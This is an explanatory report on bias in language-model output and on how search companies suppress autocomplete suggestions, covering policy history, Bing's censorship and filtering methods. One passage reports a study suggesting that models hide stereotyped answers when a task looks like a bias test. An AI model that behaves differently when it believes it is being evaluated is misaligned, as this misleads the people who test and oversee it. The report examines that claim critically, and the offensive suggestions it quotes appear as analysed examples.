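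A ratio of 1 means that the role makes no difference. In stories about work, the median ratio for Asian women across the five models was 3.75, so their share of the people needing help was nearly four times their share of the people giving it. In stories about school, the ratio was 0.45, so they appeared more often as the star student.

A name is an imperfect guide to race, particularly for black Americans and Native Americans, many of whom have names that are also common among white people. Counting by name could therefore exaggerate the number of white characters. That error would explain less of the difference between the strong and weak roles, because characters in both were counted the same way.

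A filter that checks stories one at a time could not catch this, because there is nothing wrong with a single story in which a doctor treats an Asian woman. The harm comes from the pattern across thousands of stories, as with the softball suggestions for girls.

### What has changed in newer models?

The models in these studies are now old, and most of Leidinger and Rogers's were small even by 2024 standards. Leading models have since improved greatly on some standard tests. One such test, BBQ, describes an ambiguous situation involving two people from different groups and checks whether the model blames one of them without evidence. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ and that modern models rarely produce openly harmful text.

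They nevertheless found stereotypes in all 23 recent models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus. They collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as a high income, and left the model to choose the rest. The researchers then looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often, using a ratio called lift:

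lift = P(character is Jewish, given a high income) ÷ P(character is Jewish)

In an invented example, if 3% of all characters were Jewish but 9% of rich characters were, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept statistically reliable links with a lift of at least 2 and asked 247 people in Britain to rate them. Each model had between 20 and 45 links that the raters considered harmful stereotypes. Ten models made rich characters Jewish unusually often, which repeats the belief behind Yahoo's suggestion "why are Jews so [rich]". Larger and more capable models did no better.

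The counts do not show how many stories contained a stereotype. A lift of 2 could mean that a characteristic appeared in two stories out of 100 instead of one. British raters may also have missed or misjudged stereotypes from other countries. That matters because about half of the harmful links in a model's stories appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, which sells tests of AI systems and benefits when they find problems.

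Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful links, but instructions encouraging diverse and inclusive characters did not. This fits the mixed results of the older safety prompt, which asked for fairness in general terms.

Small open models show less evidence of progress. *AfriStereo* (2025) tested 11 of them on stereotypes from Africa, and nine preferred the stereotyped version 63% to 78% of the time. Models from 2023 and 2024 did no better than those from 2019 to 2022.

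### Does a short completion predict a real conversation?

People rarely send a chatbot an unfinished question such as "why are older women". In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether results from one kind of request carry over to another. They gave seven recent models seven kinds of task covering nine kinds of bias. In one task, the model chose which of two people should have authority or resources. In another, it completed a sentence about a member of a group in a positive or negative way.

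GPT-5.4-mini refused to make 22.9% of the decisions and chose the stereotyped option in all the rest. It refused only 1.6% of the sentence completions, and 57% of those it wrote were stereotyped. Across all seven models, the rates of stereotyped responses were 98% for decisions and 82% for completions. When the models had to pick the more plausible of two scenarios, the rate was only 54%.

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, conclude that models suppress bias when a task looks like a bias test and show it when the task is less obvious. The refusal rates fit this explanation, but the models that answered gave more stereotyped answers on the more obvious test, choosing a leader by caste or sex. The figures better support the simpler conclusion that a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its score on another.

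The setting of a request also affects how often models choose stereotypes. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), every model tested, including Grok 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose more stereotypes when the scene was set in 1990. A test that uses a short completion with no time, place or reader gives a single figure, although the models' behaviour varies with all three.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, tested models on questions closer to ordinary use. They used a few handwritten examples to have a language model generate realistic questions, each in versions that differed only in a person's sex, race or religion. In one question, a company founder asked for an email proposing how to divide shares among three founders. Grok 4 gave the founder who asked 40% if he was a man, but proposed equal shares of 33% if she was a woman.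 Every model tested showed some bias, though GPT-5 showed the least.

The researchers kept only questions that had already brought out bias, so their results show that bias can occur but don't measure how often. They cite earlier work that found limited bias in average conversations. Models could still show serious bias on a few kinds of request, just as autocomplete can make harmful suggestions even though most searches never bring one up.

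Advice can also be stereotyped without mentioning a stereotype. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) analysed 345,000 decisions by six models and found that the models disproportionately advised users who said they were autistic to avoid stressful situations. "You could skip the party" is harmless advice, and right for some people. The bias is visible only in comparison with the advice other users receive, which the autistic user can't see.

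A language model may infer a user's group even if the user never names it. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), researchers trained a small program to read a model's internal state and predict how the model had classified the user. For Google's Gemma, the program predicted "Asian" 98.8% of the time after a conversation containing stereotypes about Asian people, compared with 7.4% without them. A test that consists of one unfinished question gives the model no earlier conversation from which to infer the user's group.

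Generating 20-token completions takes little compute and can reveal which stereotypes a model can produce. This is a sensible test for a model that will write search suggestions, but it can't show how a chatbot will treat a user over an hour of conversation.

### Did developers care more about lawsuits than stereotypes?

Leidinger and Rogers argue that AI developers, like search companies before them, concentrated safety training on legal liability and neglected stereotyping. They cite developers' own lists of the subjects they covered. Meta's list for Llama-2 included crime, hateful and harmful activities, and unqualified medical or legal advice, but had no separate category for stereotyping. Reports on older models, such as GPT-3, included bias test results, but reports on newer models seldom did.

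The evidence for neglect is stronger than the evidence that fear of lawsuits caused it. Meta's list included discrimination, and Llama-2 refused 83.5% of questions about peoples and ethnicities, even though a stereotype about a whole group rarely gives anyone grounds to sue for defamation. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would presumably have worked hardest on false claims about named people and on bad professional advice. Leidinger and Rogers tested neither, so they can't show that the models handled those subjects better.

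Their account of search engines also suggests another motive, avoiding bad press. They describe companies removing shocking suggestions after negative coverage, which can happen without any threat of a lawsuit. Chatbot developers have the same reason to prevent an embarrassing screenshot, but a single screenshot can't show a subtle pattern across thousands of stories.

Developers may also focus on reducing the stereotypes that researchers test for. Kumar and colleagues found more stereotyping about caste, for which they counted one published test, than about race, for which they counted seven. But models did no better on gender, which had eight tests, than on geography, which had one. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and those about age, religion and immigration as less harmful. Gender has long been a main subject of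 fairness research, so this finding fits the idea that developers focus on what researchers test, but does not prove it.

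## What do search companies suppress, and why did their rules change?

In 2010 Google suppressed suggestions for only a few reasons, such as pornography and hate speech. Its policy now also covers elections, health claims, private information and accusations against named people. Most of the changes it announced followed complaints from journalists, politicians or the entertainment industry. Microsoft's Bing has also suppressed suggestions to comply with Chinese law, and the same kind of political censorship affected its users in North America.

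### Early rules and their gaps

In 2010 Google introduced Google Instant, which loaded search results while people typed. It showed nothing when they typed certain words, and hackers compiled a list of them. According to The Week's *Google's instant search 'blacklist'*, the list included "lesbian" and "Latina" as well as swear words. eWeek's *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete* quotes Google's reply that it had "a narrow set of removal policies for pornography, violence and hate speech" and that its automated removals were imperfect.

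The journalist Danny Sullivan looked into these policies in a 2011 Search Engine Land article, *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work*. Google removed hateful suggestions only if they were aimed at a protected group, so "i hate my [mom]" stayed. It suggested "i hate white [girls]" and "i hate black [girls]", but not "i hate [whites]" or "i hate [blacks]".

Google did not count religions as protected groups. In January 2010 people noticed that "islam is" brought up no suggestions, while the same words about other religions did, and some of those suggestions were negative. Google told Sullivan that an employee had blocked "islam is" by mistake, thinking the rule covered religion. The company reasoned that the rule applied to "jews are" because it refers to people, but not to "judaism is". The distinction has some merit because people should be able to criticise a doctrine, but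 an insult to a religion can also hurt its followers.

Google also told Sullivan that it protected nationalities, because they refer to individuals. It had begun filtering suggestions about them in May 2010. When he checked again, the filter seemed to be off, and Google was once more suggesting that Americans were fat and lazy.

At the time, Google refused to remove negative suggestions about businesses. Jonathan Effrat, a product manager, mentioned a friend's former employer whose name brought up the suggestion "[sucks]". He thought people often had a legitimate reason for such searches, and said, "It's not really our place to say you shouldn't be searching for that."

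Google had already made an exception for copyright. In December 2010 its general counsel, Kent Walker, promised to keep terms "closely associated with piracy" out of autocomplete, as one of four measures to help copyright owners. In the announcement, Google (2010) conceded that it is hard to know when people are using a term to find illegal copies. By late January, Google had removed "torrent", "BitTorrent", "Rapidshare" and "Megaupload", according to The Register's *Google disappears torrent terms from autocomplete search results* (2011).

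Sullivan objected that BitTorrent had lawful uses, such as downloading files published by WikiLeaks. He thought Google was making an easy concession to studios and television networks, which were seeking help from Congress, while leaving sites with pirated material in its search results. He was guessing at the motive, but the timing supports his guess, since Google acted well over a year before France's highest court sided with the music industry on the same subject.

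### From "are jews [evil]" to a published policy

In June 2016 the video channel SourceFed accused Google of hiding unflattering suggestions about Hillary Clinton. PolitiFact found that Bing and Yahoo suggested "crimes" for "hillary clinton cri" but Google did not. Google replied that it had changed autocomplete "a while ago", after feedback, to avoid completing anyone's name with offensive or disparaging terms.

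That December the journalist Carole Cadwalladr typed "are jews" into Google, which suggested "[a race]", "[white]", "[christians]" and "[evil]". She also got "are women [evil]" and "are muslims [bad]". The completions ending in "evil" or "bad" are compositional harms. Her article in the Observer quoted Sullivan as saying he had thought Google stopped offering suggestions about religions in 2011, according to Santa Clara University. Sullivan specializes in search engines, and if he did not know the rule, ordinary users had little chance of knowing it.

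Google said it acted within hours of hearing about the suggestions. CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016) reports that Google removed the ones about Jews and women but left "are muslims [bad]". Cadwalladr's article had exposed all three, so bad publicity can't explain why Google treated them differently. Perhaps Google considered "bad" milder than "evil".

In April 2017 Google gave all users a link for reporting suggestions and, for the first time, published its reasons for removing them. Google wanted to use the reports to improve its filters. A report did not usually remove a suggestion immediately, but many reports about the same suggestion could lead to a quick manual review.

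Pandu Nayak, who worked on search quality at Google, said in an interview for Search Engine Land's *Google's 'Project Owl'* that the problem was so rare that it hardly ever appeared in the company's regular tests, and that staff were "really shellshocked" by the coverage. Google estimated that about 0.25% of daily queries were returning offensive or clearly misleading content, which would be about 15 million of its nearly six billion daily searches. That figure concerns search results rather than suggestions. Tests that measure average quality can easily miss a harm this rare, even though a journalist who knows what to type can find it in minutes.

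The new tool did not solve the problem quickly. In early 2018, WIRED found more offensive suggestions about gender, race, religion and Adolf Hitler, according to Slashdot's *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Vile Suggestions*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Autocomplete Search Prediction Changes* reports that Sullivan had by then left journalism for Google and was answering on Twitter many complaints about suggestions.

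That April, Google widened its rule on hate, which had covered race, religion, nationality, age and several other characteristics, to include anything people would reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced towards any individual or group. This was close to what Sullivan had proposed in 2011, when he urged all search engines to drop negative suggestions about any person, company or group instead of relying on protected categories. Google also began removing suggestions that glorify or trivialise violence, or that disparage its victims.

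Google said it might make exceptions to the wider rule if there was a compelling public interest in a suggestion, or if the query clearly referred to a song or book. For example, a sensitive song title could appear with the word "lyrics". "stupid girl [jennifer nettles]" might not qualify, because a filter would have to recognise the singer's name to tell that the query referred to a song.

Google also stated a general principle that autocomplete "should not shock users with unexpected or unwanted predictions". Unlike a list of banned subjects, it covers harm that depends on context.

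### Elections and the attempt on Trump's life

In September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, Google stopped showing suggestions that could be read as supporting or opposing a candidate or party, or as claims about how to vote. Engadget explained that under this rule Google would suggest neither "you can vote by [phone]" nor "you can't vote by [phone]". One of these is presumably true in any given place, but Google avoids deciding which by suppressing both. Likewise, "donate to" should not bring up any party. Hazen and colleagues had proposed a similar rule for politicians, dropping praise along with abuse.

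David Graff of Google accepted that the rule would block some harmless suggestions, according to NWPB's *Google Will Block Its Autocomplete Suggestions For Some Election-Related Searches*. He said the company wanted to be "particularly conservative" about elections. In October Google also described an automatic system that deals with data voids by withholding suggestions when a search is unlikely to lead to reliable material, such as one about a rumour after a major news event.

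A rule may soon become outdated. On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania. Later that month, people noticed that Google was not suggesting searches about the attack, and some accused it of interfering in the election. Elon Musk pointed to a search that brought up Donald Duck. On 29 July, Google told Fortune (2024) that it had taken no "manual action" against the suggestions and was working on improvements.

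Google's vice-president for government affairs, Isakowitz, gave a fuller explanation in reply to a complaint from Senator Roger Marshall. He said that Google blocked suggestions about hypothetical violence against current political figures but not historical ones, which was why searches about an attempt to assassinate President Truman were unaffected (Isakowitz, 2024). A suggestion about assassinating Trump would have been inappropriate before 13 July, but afterwards it referred to the biggest news story in the country, and the filter still blocked it as hypothetical.

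Isakowitz attributed the lack of suggestions for "president donald" to a different cause, a bug that also affected suggestions for Barack Obama and other former presidents from both parties. Typing "vice president k" had brought up nothing either. These explanations are plausible, because a filter designed to favour Kamala Harris would probably not have hidden suggestions about her too. But Google gave them only after public accusations and a senator's letter, and outsiders still could not inspect the filter.

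### What does Google's policy cover now?

Google's current policy bars suggestions that are dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit, violent, vulgar or related to terrorism. Google also has four rules specifically for autocomplete. The examples in the table apply those rules to suggestions discussed earlier and are not Google's own.

| Subject | What Google does not allow | Likely example |
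|---|---|---|
| Elections | A position on a politician or party, or a claim about voting or the integrity of an election | "you can vote by [phone]" |
| Health | Medical claims that could be dangerous | "garlic [cures cancer]" |
| Named people | Disparaging or sensitive terms, including private information that could lead to harassment or fraud | "(person) is [scum]" |
| Serious wrongdoing | Accusations against people or groups without well-established or expert evidence | "serial killer [name]", if the person is innocent |

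The rule on serious wrongdoing is the hardest to apply, because someone has to check the evidence behind the accusation.

The policy handles some contextual harms poorly. "Why do teens [commit suicide]" breaks none of the four rules. Google says on its help page that its systems should not unintentionally shock people, which would be a reason not to suggest this query to someone who has typed only "why do teens". But the policy does not specify how much someone must type before a grave suggestion is no longer a surprise.

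Google also allows exceptions for artistic, educational, historical, documentary and scientific material, and for anything that helps people understand current events. A reviewer could use that last exception to keep many negative suggestions about politicians. People can therefore use the policy to argue that Google should remove a suggestion, but they can't reliably predict whether it will.

### How do Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo differ?

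Bing supplied autocomplete suggestions to DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in 2022, according to Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022). A decision by Microsoft can therefore affect people who deliberately avoid its search engine.

An audit by Leidinger and Rogers found that Yahoo and DuckDuckGo gave different suggestions. If both were using Bing's suggestions at the time, at least one must have changed or filtered them.

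Search engines' suggestions can also differ for reasons other than suppression. In 2009 "climategate", a name for the controversy over climate scientists' leaked emails, appeared among Google's suggestions and soon vanished. People suspected that Google had removed it manually. Google told Sullivan that its system had added the query during a surge in searches and dropped it because the interest did not last. Bing, which ranked suggestions differently, still offered it in 2011.

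Liu and colleagues note that Baidu does not publish a policy on suggestions. Users in China therefore can't look up why a suggestion is missing, although they can guess some of the reasons. For example, Baidu has suppressed every suggestion for "xi jin", the beginning of President Xi Jinping's name.

### China's orders to Bing

Chinese law requires internet companies to censor what their users write, and this extends to suggestions because they come from users' searches. *Microsoft's Bing told by China to suspend auto-suggest search feature* (South China Morning Post) reports that in December 2021 the authorities told Bing to turn off suggestions in China for 30 days. The feature was working again by 17 January, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In March 2022 a government agency ordered another suspension, for seven days. *China requires Microsoft's Bing to suspend auto-suggest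 feature* (The Star, 2022) notes that Bing gave no reason for it.

Global Times quoted an industry observer as saying that Chinese companies often have to suspend services too, and that people should not read too much into the order. Even so, a company that can lose a feature for a month has a strong reason to suppress anything that might annoy the authorities.

In the week that the first suspension began, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, was testing whether Bing suppressed people's names. It took 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters from Wikipedia. It entered each name without its last letter, then in full, then in full followed by a space. The researchers counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it even though, according to Microsoft's figures, people in the country being tested had searched for it at least 35 times in six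 months. This requirement made their results more reliable than those of audits that treat every empty list as suppression.

In the American version of Bing, 32 names in Chinese characters met this definition, and 30 of them were politically sensitive in China. Only 11 of 120 randomly chosen uncensored names were politically sensitive there, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Among names in English letters, Bing suppressed 11 that were politically sensitive in China, including Xi Jinping and the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo, but most of the other suppressed names were of people connected with pornography or erotica. The political names made up 1.7% of the suppressed group and 0.8% of the uncensored sample, too small a difference to draw a conclusion from. Bing might also have been bad at suggesting Chinese names in general. The researchers therefore looked only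 at names in pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in Latin letters. All eight that Bing suppressed were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of the 120 it did not suppress.

In May 2022 the researchers tested all 366 dates, written in the form "june fourth". In the American version of Bing, "june fourth" was the only date that produced no suggestions. The Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, and Chinese companies commonly censor references to the date.

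According to Thubron's *Report says Microsoft is censoring politically sensitive Chinese names in the US*, Microsoft blamed human error. It had given the same explanation in 2021, when Bing's image search outside China returned no results for "tank man", the unidentified protester who stood in front of a column of tanks. Across 41 national and regional versions of Bing, the American suggestions closely resembled those of the versions for China, so the systems may have accidentally shared lists or filters. The tests show that Bing's suppression followed Chinese political concerns, but not that anyone at Microsoft decided to apply it to Americans.

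The effect on users was the same either way. Among the suppressed names written in Chinese characters, Americans searched most for Zhang Gaoli, a former vice-premier whom the tennis player Peng Shuai had accused of sexual assault a month before the test. Bing also suppressed the name of Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned colleagues about early COVID-19 infections in Wuhan. The search box in the Windows Start menu, which people also use to open programs, showed the same censored suggestions if the computer's region was set to the United States.

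### Britain's rules on suggestions

Democratic governments have begun to regulate suggestions too. Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom writes codes that search companies can follow to meet their legal duties. It issued its first codes on illegal content in March 2025, according to the UK government. A company that uses other measures must keep a record of how they meet the duties and protect freedom of expression.

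Under the draft consolidated version of Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), general search engines with more than seven million monthly users in the UK should give people an easy way to report search suggestions that appear to lead to certain kinds of illegal material. The company should then consider whether the wording creates "a clear and material risk" that users will encounter illegal content. If it does, the company should stop recommending that suggestion to anyone in the UK.

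Like the BGH's rule in Germany, this measure relies on someone noticing and reporting a suggestion. But it concerns the pages a suggestion leads to, not anyone's reputation. It would not cover "girls are [bad at math]", because that stereotype, though harmful, doesn't lead to anything illegal.

Ofcom's measures on suicide mainly cover what a search engine shows after a search. When someone looks for information about suicide, a large search engine should prominently show a 24-hour helpline and links to support. This is useful whether the person typed the whole query or picked a suggestion, and the company does not have to guess why they are asking.

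The draft code lets website owners appeal if a safety measure removes their pages from search results or lowers their ranking. It includes no such appeal for suppressed suggestions, although users can complain more generally that a company has failed to protect freedom of expression.

### Is suppression censorship?

People who object to suppression worry that a few companies decide which questions look normal, usually without telling anyone what they have removed. The Bing case shows the worry is reasonable. Bing gave American users no notice that names were missing, and researchers needed a list of more than 100,000 names to find the pattern.

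Google's standard reply to complaints about suppressed suggestions is that anyone can still type the full query and get results. This is a good reply to the charge of hiding facts only if the company leaves the results alone. Bing also censors results in China, and Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023) found that Bing's censorship there in many ways exceeded that of Chinese search companies.

The reply also assumes that people know what they want to search for. Google says it prefers the word "prediction" because autocomplete helps people finish a search they already intended and does not propose new ones. If that were always true, suppression would only make users type for a few more seconds. But Google also justifies its policy on names by saying that people might form an impression of someone from predictions alone. Users can therefore also learn from predictions about a real scandal they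 had not heard of.

Bing's data offer some evidence that a missing suggestion changes what people search for. For a time Bing suggested "hillary clinton[-age]", with a hyphen that hardly anyone would type, but not the same words with a space. Citizen Lab found that between October 2021 and April 2022, people searched for the hyphenated version 13,710 times and the ordinary one 10,212 times. Both versions mean the same thing, so the figures show that people accept the engine's wording. We can't tell from them how many people would not have searched for her age at all if Bing had suggested neither.

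Sullivan's 2011 article describes a skydiving company that complained because its name brought up "[death]" and "[accident]" after a customer died in a jump. The suggestions were accurate and useful to anyone choosing where to jump, but they also implied that the company was at fault, which may have been untrue. Sullivan wanted search engines to drop such suggestions because the search results would show the accident with more context. Dropping them would protect the company, but a beginner who doesn't think to search for accidents wouldn't see those results.

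Users seem willing to accept some suppression. The 20 people Jhaver interviewed expected more moderation from search engines than from social media, and mostly held search companies responsible for bad suggestions. They also said they were losing confidence in how these companies moderate. They valued the option to report a suggestion, but all of them thought the reporting links were too hard to find. They wanted to know what happened to their reports and why, and to see the sources behind each suggestion.

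A larger survey suggests that people dislike silent removal. Urman and colleagues asked a representative sample of 398 American adults about ways to handle misleading or offensive material in web search. Informing users about the material had the most support, and removing results completely had the least. Respondents might object less to removing suggestions, since the results remain available. But companies usually suppress suggestions without notice, so they aren't using the approach respondents liked best. A short message saying that some suggestions are missing would be easy to add and would answer part of the censorship objection, though after a person's name it might make users suspect that the missing suggestions were damaging.

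### Did press attention, law or principle change the rules?

Press attention best explains when Google acted. The company removed "are jews [evil]" within hours, and in 2017 it acknowledged revising its policy after "tough questions" about shocking suggestions. The problem was years old by then. Baker and Potts had published their audit in 2013, and Google already had the searches that produced the suggestions.

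The public record probably exaggerates the influence of the press, though. Companies tend to explain their rules when they are accused of wrongdoing, and say less about changes that nobody asked about. In 2016, Google responded to accusations that it was protecting Clinton by mentioning that it had introduced the filter on names "a while ago". It may have made other changes that it never discussed publicly.

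Lawsuits more often led to narrow removals. Kayser-Bril reports that Google's Polish branch agreed in 2016 to remove slanderous suggestions about one person just before the case went to court. In another case, a French court ordered Google to stop suggesting "arnaque" (scam) with the name of a distance-learning company. When Sullivan ran a few tests afterward, Google seemed to have stopped adding the word after any company's name, which would go further than the court required, but it still suggested company names after "arnaque".

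The law may have had a broader influence on the rule about names. Most of the lawsuits concerned names, and Google now admits that it treats them with particular caution. Google attributes that rule to feedback from users, but years of lawsuits would have given the company another reason to be careful.

Google's principles do not explain its early rules well. In 2011 it had a reason for leaving religions unprotected, but by 2018 it was protecting people from hatred based on religion. It also applied its principles unevenly in 2016, when it left "are muslims [bad]" in place. Principles do help explain how far Google went once it decided to act. In 2018 it could have deleted only the suggestions that journalists had complained about, but it extended the rule to every group. Its election rule was similarly broad, covering praise as well as criticism, and Google introduced it before the vote.

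A company that relies on complaints will be slower to find harms that few journalists look for. That may be one reason Rogers found weaker moderation in some languages than in English, six years after Google published its policy.

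## How are harmful suggestions found and blocked, and where does blocking fail?

A search company that has decided what to suppress still has to find it among millions of logged queries. Gupta and Santos (2017), in *Learning to classify inappropriate query-completions*, estimate that 5% to 10% of the queries autocomplete draws on are unfit to suggest. According to Hazen and colleagues, companies collect examples of harmful queries, then build filters that recognise others like them. They usually run several filters because each one misses some harmful queries.

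The invented list below shows what each method can do. It contains the nine most common searches that begin with the name of Mara Quill, the mayor of a small town.

| Place | Suggestion | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mara quill [is a liar] | An insult |
| 2 | mara quill [is scum] | A cruder insult |
| 3 | mara quill [flood fund yacht] | A false rumour that she bought a yacht with flood relief money |
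| 4 | mara quill [is an eediot] | An insult in disguised spelling |
| 5 | mara quill [office hours] | An ordinary search |
| 6 | mara quill [pond scum cleanup] | Her project to clean the town pond |
| 7 | mara quill [stupid questions] | The title of her book |
| 8 | mara quill [speeches zipload] | A planted advertisement for a site that spreads harmful software |
| 9 | mara quill [is great] | Praise |

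### Finding examples

User reports are the simplest way to find harmful suggestions. One of Quill's supporters might report "[is scum]", and the company could remove it the same day, but people would already have seen it. In October 2018, the website How-To Geek found racist suggestions on Bing and Yahoo, even with the filter for explicit material on. Microsoft later removed them, according to Engadget's *Bing and Yahoo were suggesting offensive search terms* (2018).

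Companies employ red teams, people who search for bad suggestions, to find problems before users do. A red team can discover a kind of harm that the developers had not thought of, but it can miss anything that requires local knowledge to recognise, such as the rumour about the yacht.

Templates make the search for harmful suggestions more systematic. The company replaces every name in the log with "(person)" and counts what follows "(person) is". Thousands of people have searched for somebody's name with "is a liar", so a reviewer who flags that ending once covers every name. But "flood fund yacht" follows only one name, so it never becomes common enough to review.

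Software can also look for queries that resemble known bad ones. It represents each query as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar numbers to queries that lead people to click on similar pages. "Eediot" may then have an embedding close to that of "idiot" despite the different spelling. This method finds new wordings of a known harm but is likely to miss harms unlike any in the known bad queries.

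Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, used the other searches that people made in the same session. Mahabal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest*, started with 20 queries about drugs. They found 210 words and phrases that often appeared in the same sessions, and used those to collect 4,711 common drug queries. They then scored every query in the log:

score = (sessions that also contain at least three other drug queries + 1) ÷ (all sessions that contain the query + 30)

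A query that appeared in 100 sessions, 40 of them about drugs, would score (40 + 1) ÷ (100 + 30), or 0.32. A query counted as a drug query if it scored at least 0.1 and had appeared in at least ten sessions. Adding 30 to the denominator keeps a few coincidences from giving a rare query a high score.

This approach deals well with queries whose meaning differs from their literal wording. "Wake and bake" contains no drug word but refers to smoking marijuana in the morning, while "instant pot meal" contains "pot" but is about a pressure cooker. The method expanded the 20 queries to 15,670, and 99.3% of the 2,000 that people checked were about drugs. Pinterest also used it to find examples for its other unsafe categories, and retrained its filter on them. Unsafe suggestions then fell by 90%, while measures of how much people used the site changed by less than 1%. This suggests that the filter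 didn't block many good suggestions overall, although such an average could hide losses on a few subjects.

Companies can reduce labelling work with active learning, in which people label only the queries that a classifier (a program trained to sort harmful queries from harmless ones) is least sure about. "Mara quill [stupid questions]" would be a good candidate. A person who looked it up would find that it refers to a book and label it harmless, which would train the classifier not to flag similar titles.

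The last method checks the pages a query leads to. Hiemstra mentions "Did the holocaust [happen]", a suggestion whose top result was a neo-Nazi website. A student could innocently ask that question, so the page is better evidence of harm than the wording. The same check would catch the "zipload" advertisement. However, people can also manipulate search results, including those for harmless queries.

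None of these methods would reliably find the yacht rumour. Quill would probably have to report it herself.

### What each filter removes

Suppose a search engine shows four suggestions and applies its filters one after another. Each time a filter removes an entry, the next one on the list takes its place.

| Filters applied | What users see after "mara quill" |
|---|---|
| None | is a liar; is scum; flood fund yacht; is an eediot |
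| Block list of words | is a liar; flood fund yacht; is an eediot; office hours |
| + Grammar | flood fund yacht; is an eediot; office hours; stupid questions |
| + Classifier | flood fund yacht; office hours; speeches zipload; is great |
| + Check of linked pages | flood fund yacht; office hours; is great |

The block list contains the word "scum", so it removes the insult but also wrongly removes the suggestion about the pond project. A company can avoid that mistake by listing whole queries instead of single words. A moderator can add a query to such a list at once, and it stays blocked even if a later version of the classifier misses it. But the list only blocks exact matches, so an entry for "mara quill is scum" does not block "mara quill is total scum".

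A grammar is a set of patterns such as "(person) is (insult)" and "why is (person) so (insult)". Software recognises the name, then compares the rest of the query with a list of insults. This catches "(person) is a liar" without banning the word "liar" everywhere, so it deals directly with one kind of compositional harm. It works best on short, common queries. It misses spellings that aren't on the list, such as "eediot", and people have to keep adding patterns for longer or more unusual insults.

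The classifier may catch "eediot" because it has seen similar spellings, but it may also remove the title of Quill's book. Gupta and Santos measured this trade-off by comparing a small neural network with a commercial search engine's block lists. The block lists contained tens of thousands of terms, plus paired lists for combinations such as "beheading" with "video". They collected 79,174 suggestions, mostly harmless, by entering the first halves of queries that contained offensive terms. At least five crowd workers judged each suggestion.

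| | Block lists | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inappropriate queries caught (recall) | 49% | 65% |
| Share of blocked queries that were inappropriate (precision) | 70% | 51% |
| Per 100 inappropriate queries: caught | 49 | 65 |
| Per 100 inappropriate queries: harmless ones also blocked | 21 | 62 |

The network caught 16 more inappropriate queries but also wrongly suppressed 41 more acceptable ones. Gupta and Santos think that, for geopolitical and legal reasons, search companies should prefer false suppressions to missed inappropriate queries. Whether 41 is too many depends on how harmful the 16 queries are. It would be reasonable if they were for suicide instructions, but not if they were only mildly rude.

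Some of the apparent errors came from the labels. A query counted as inappropriate if at least 20% of the judgments said so, rather than a majority. By this rule "batman jokes" was inappropriate, and the network's decision to allow it counted as an error. The test may also be unfair to the block lists, because the queries came from suggestions that a search engine was already showing, so the sample excluded any that its own filters had removed.

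Better training data can make classifiers much more accurate. Pinterest's classifier matched the evidence from search sessions on 99% of unsafe queries and 97% of safe ones. It still blocked "beat up truck" and missed "durban poison", a variety of marijuana. Mahabal and colleagues recommend storing the common queries for which the classifier's label differs from the session evidence, and using the session evidence instead. They found queries about mental health especially hard to judge from words alone. "Its over" could refer to a football match, but people often search for it alongside queries about depression.

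Companies can also use a general-purpose language model as the classifier. Everaert and colleagues cleaned Amazon's search log with fixed patterns for personal information, then had a language model flag any remaining personal or inappropriate searches.

### When one bad suggestion replaces another

The four filters removed the insults ranked above the false rumour about the yacht, so the rumour has risen from third place to first, and people use the top suggestion far more than the ones below. Quill might have been better off if the insults had stayed, because readers could at least recognise them as abuse.

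When a prefix attracts mostly abuse, replacement also often lets through insults that a filter would usually catch. If a prefix has ten harmful candidates and the filter catches each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The N-strike rule suppresses every suggestion for a prefix if the filters detect N or more harmful ones near the top of the unfiltered list, because a list with several detectable insults probably also contains harm that the filters can't detect. With N set to 3, the rule would apply to the prefix "mara quill", since the filters recognise three of the top four entries as insults. It would also remove the yacht rumour, which no other filter caught.

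The rule would also remove suggestions about Quill's office hours, her book and the pond project, so applying it to an ordinary name would block a lot of useful suggestions. Applying it to a prefix such as "jews are" does much less harm because, as *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) points out, few people begin a search that way, and those who do often have hostile intentions. When Hazen and colleagues wrote, neither Google nor Bing suggested anything for "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are".

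If a single insult is enough to empty the list (N = 1), anyone could hide accurate criticism of a politician by searching for insults until one appeared in the list. If it takes five, most abusive lists are not blocked. A company could reasonably set a low N for groups that attract a lot of abuse and a higher N for people's names.

### Data voids and sudden news

A filter has few earlier examples to learn from when hardly anyone has searched for a topic. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in the small town of Sutherland Springs, Texas. People on Twitter and Reddit tried to connect the town, and then the gunman's name, with "Antifa", a left-wing anti-fascist movement that had nothing to do with the attack. Golebiewski and boyd report that their campaign got "Antifa" into the search suggestions. A Newsweek headline about the rumour then made the association more visible, although the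 article attributed the claim to far-right media.

Putting "Antifa" on a block list would not have made sense, because people have many good reasons to search for it. The harm came from combining it with the name of a town in the news, a combination that did not exist before that day.

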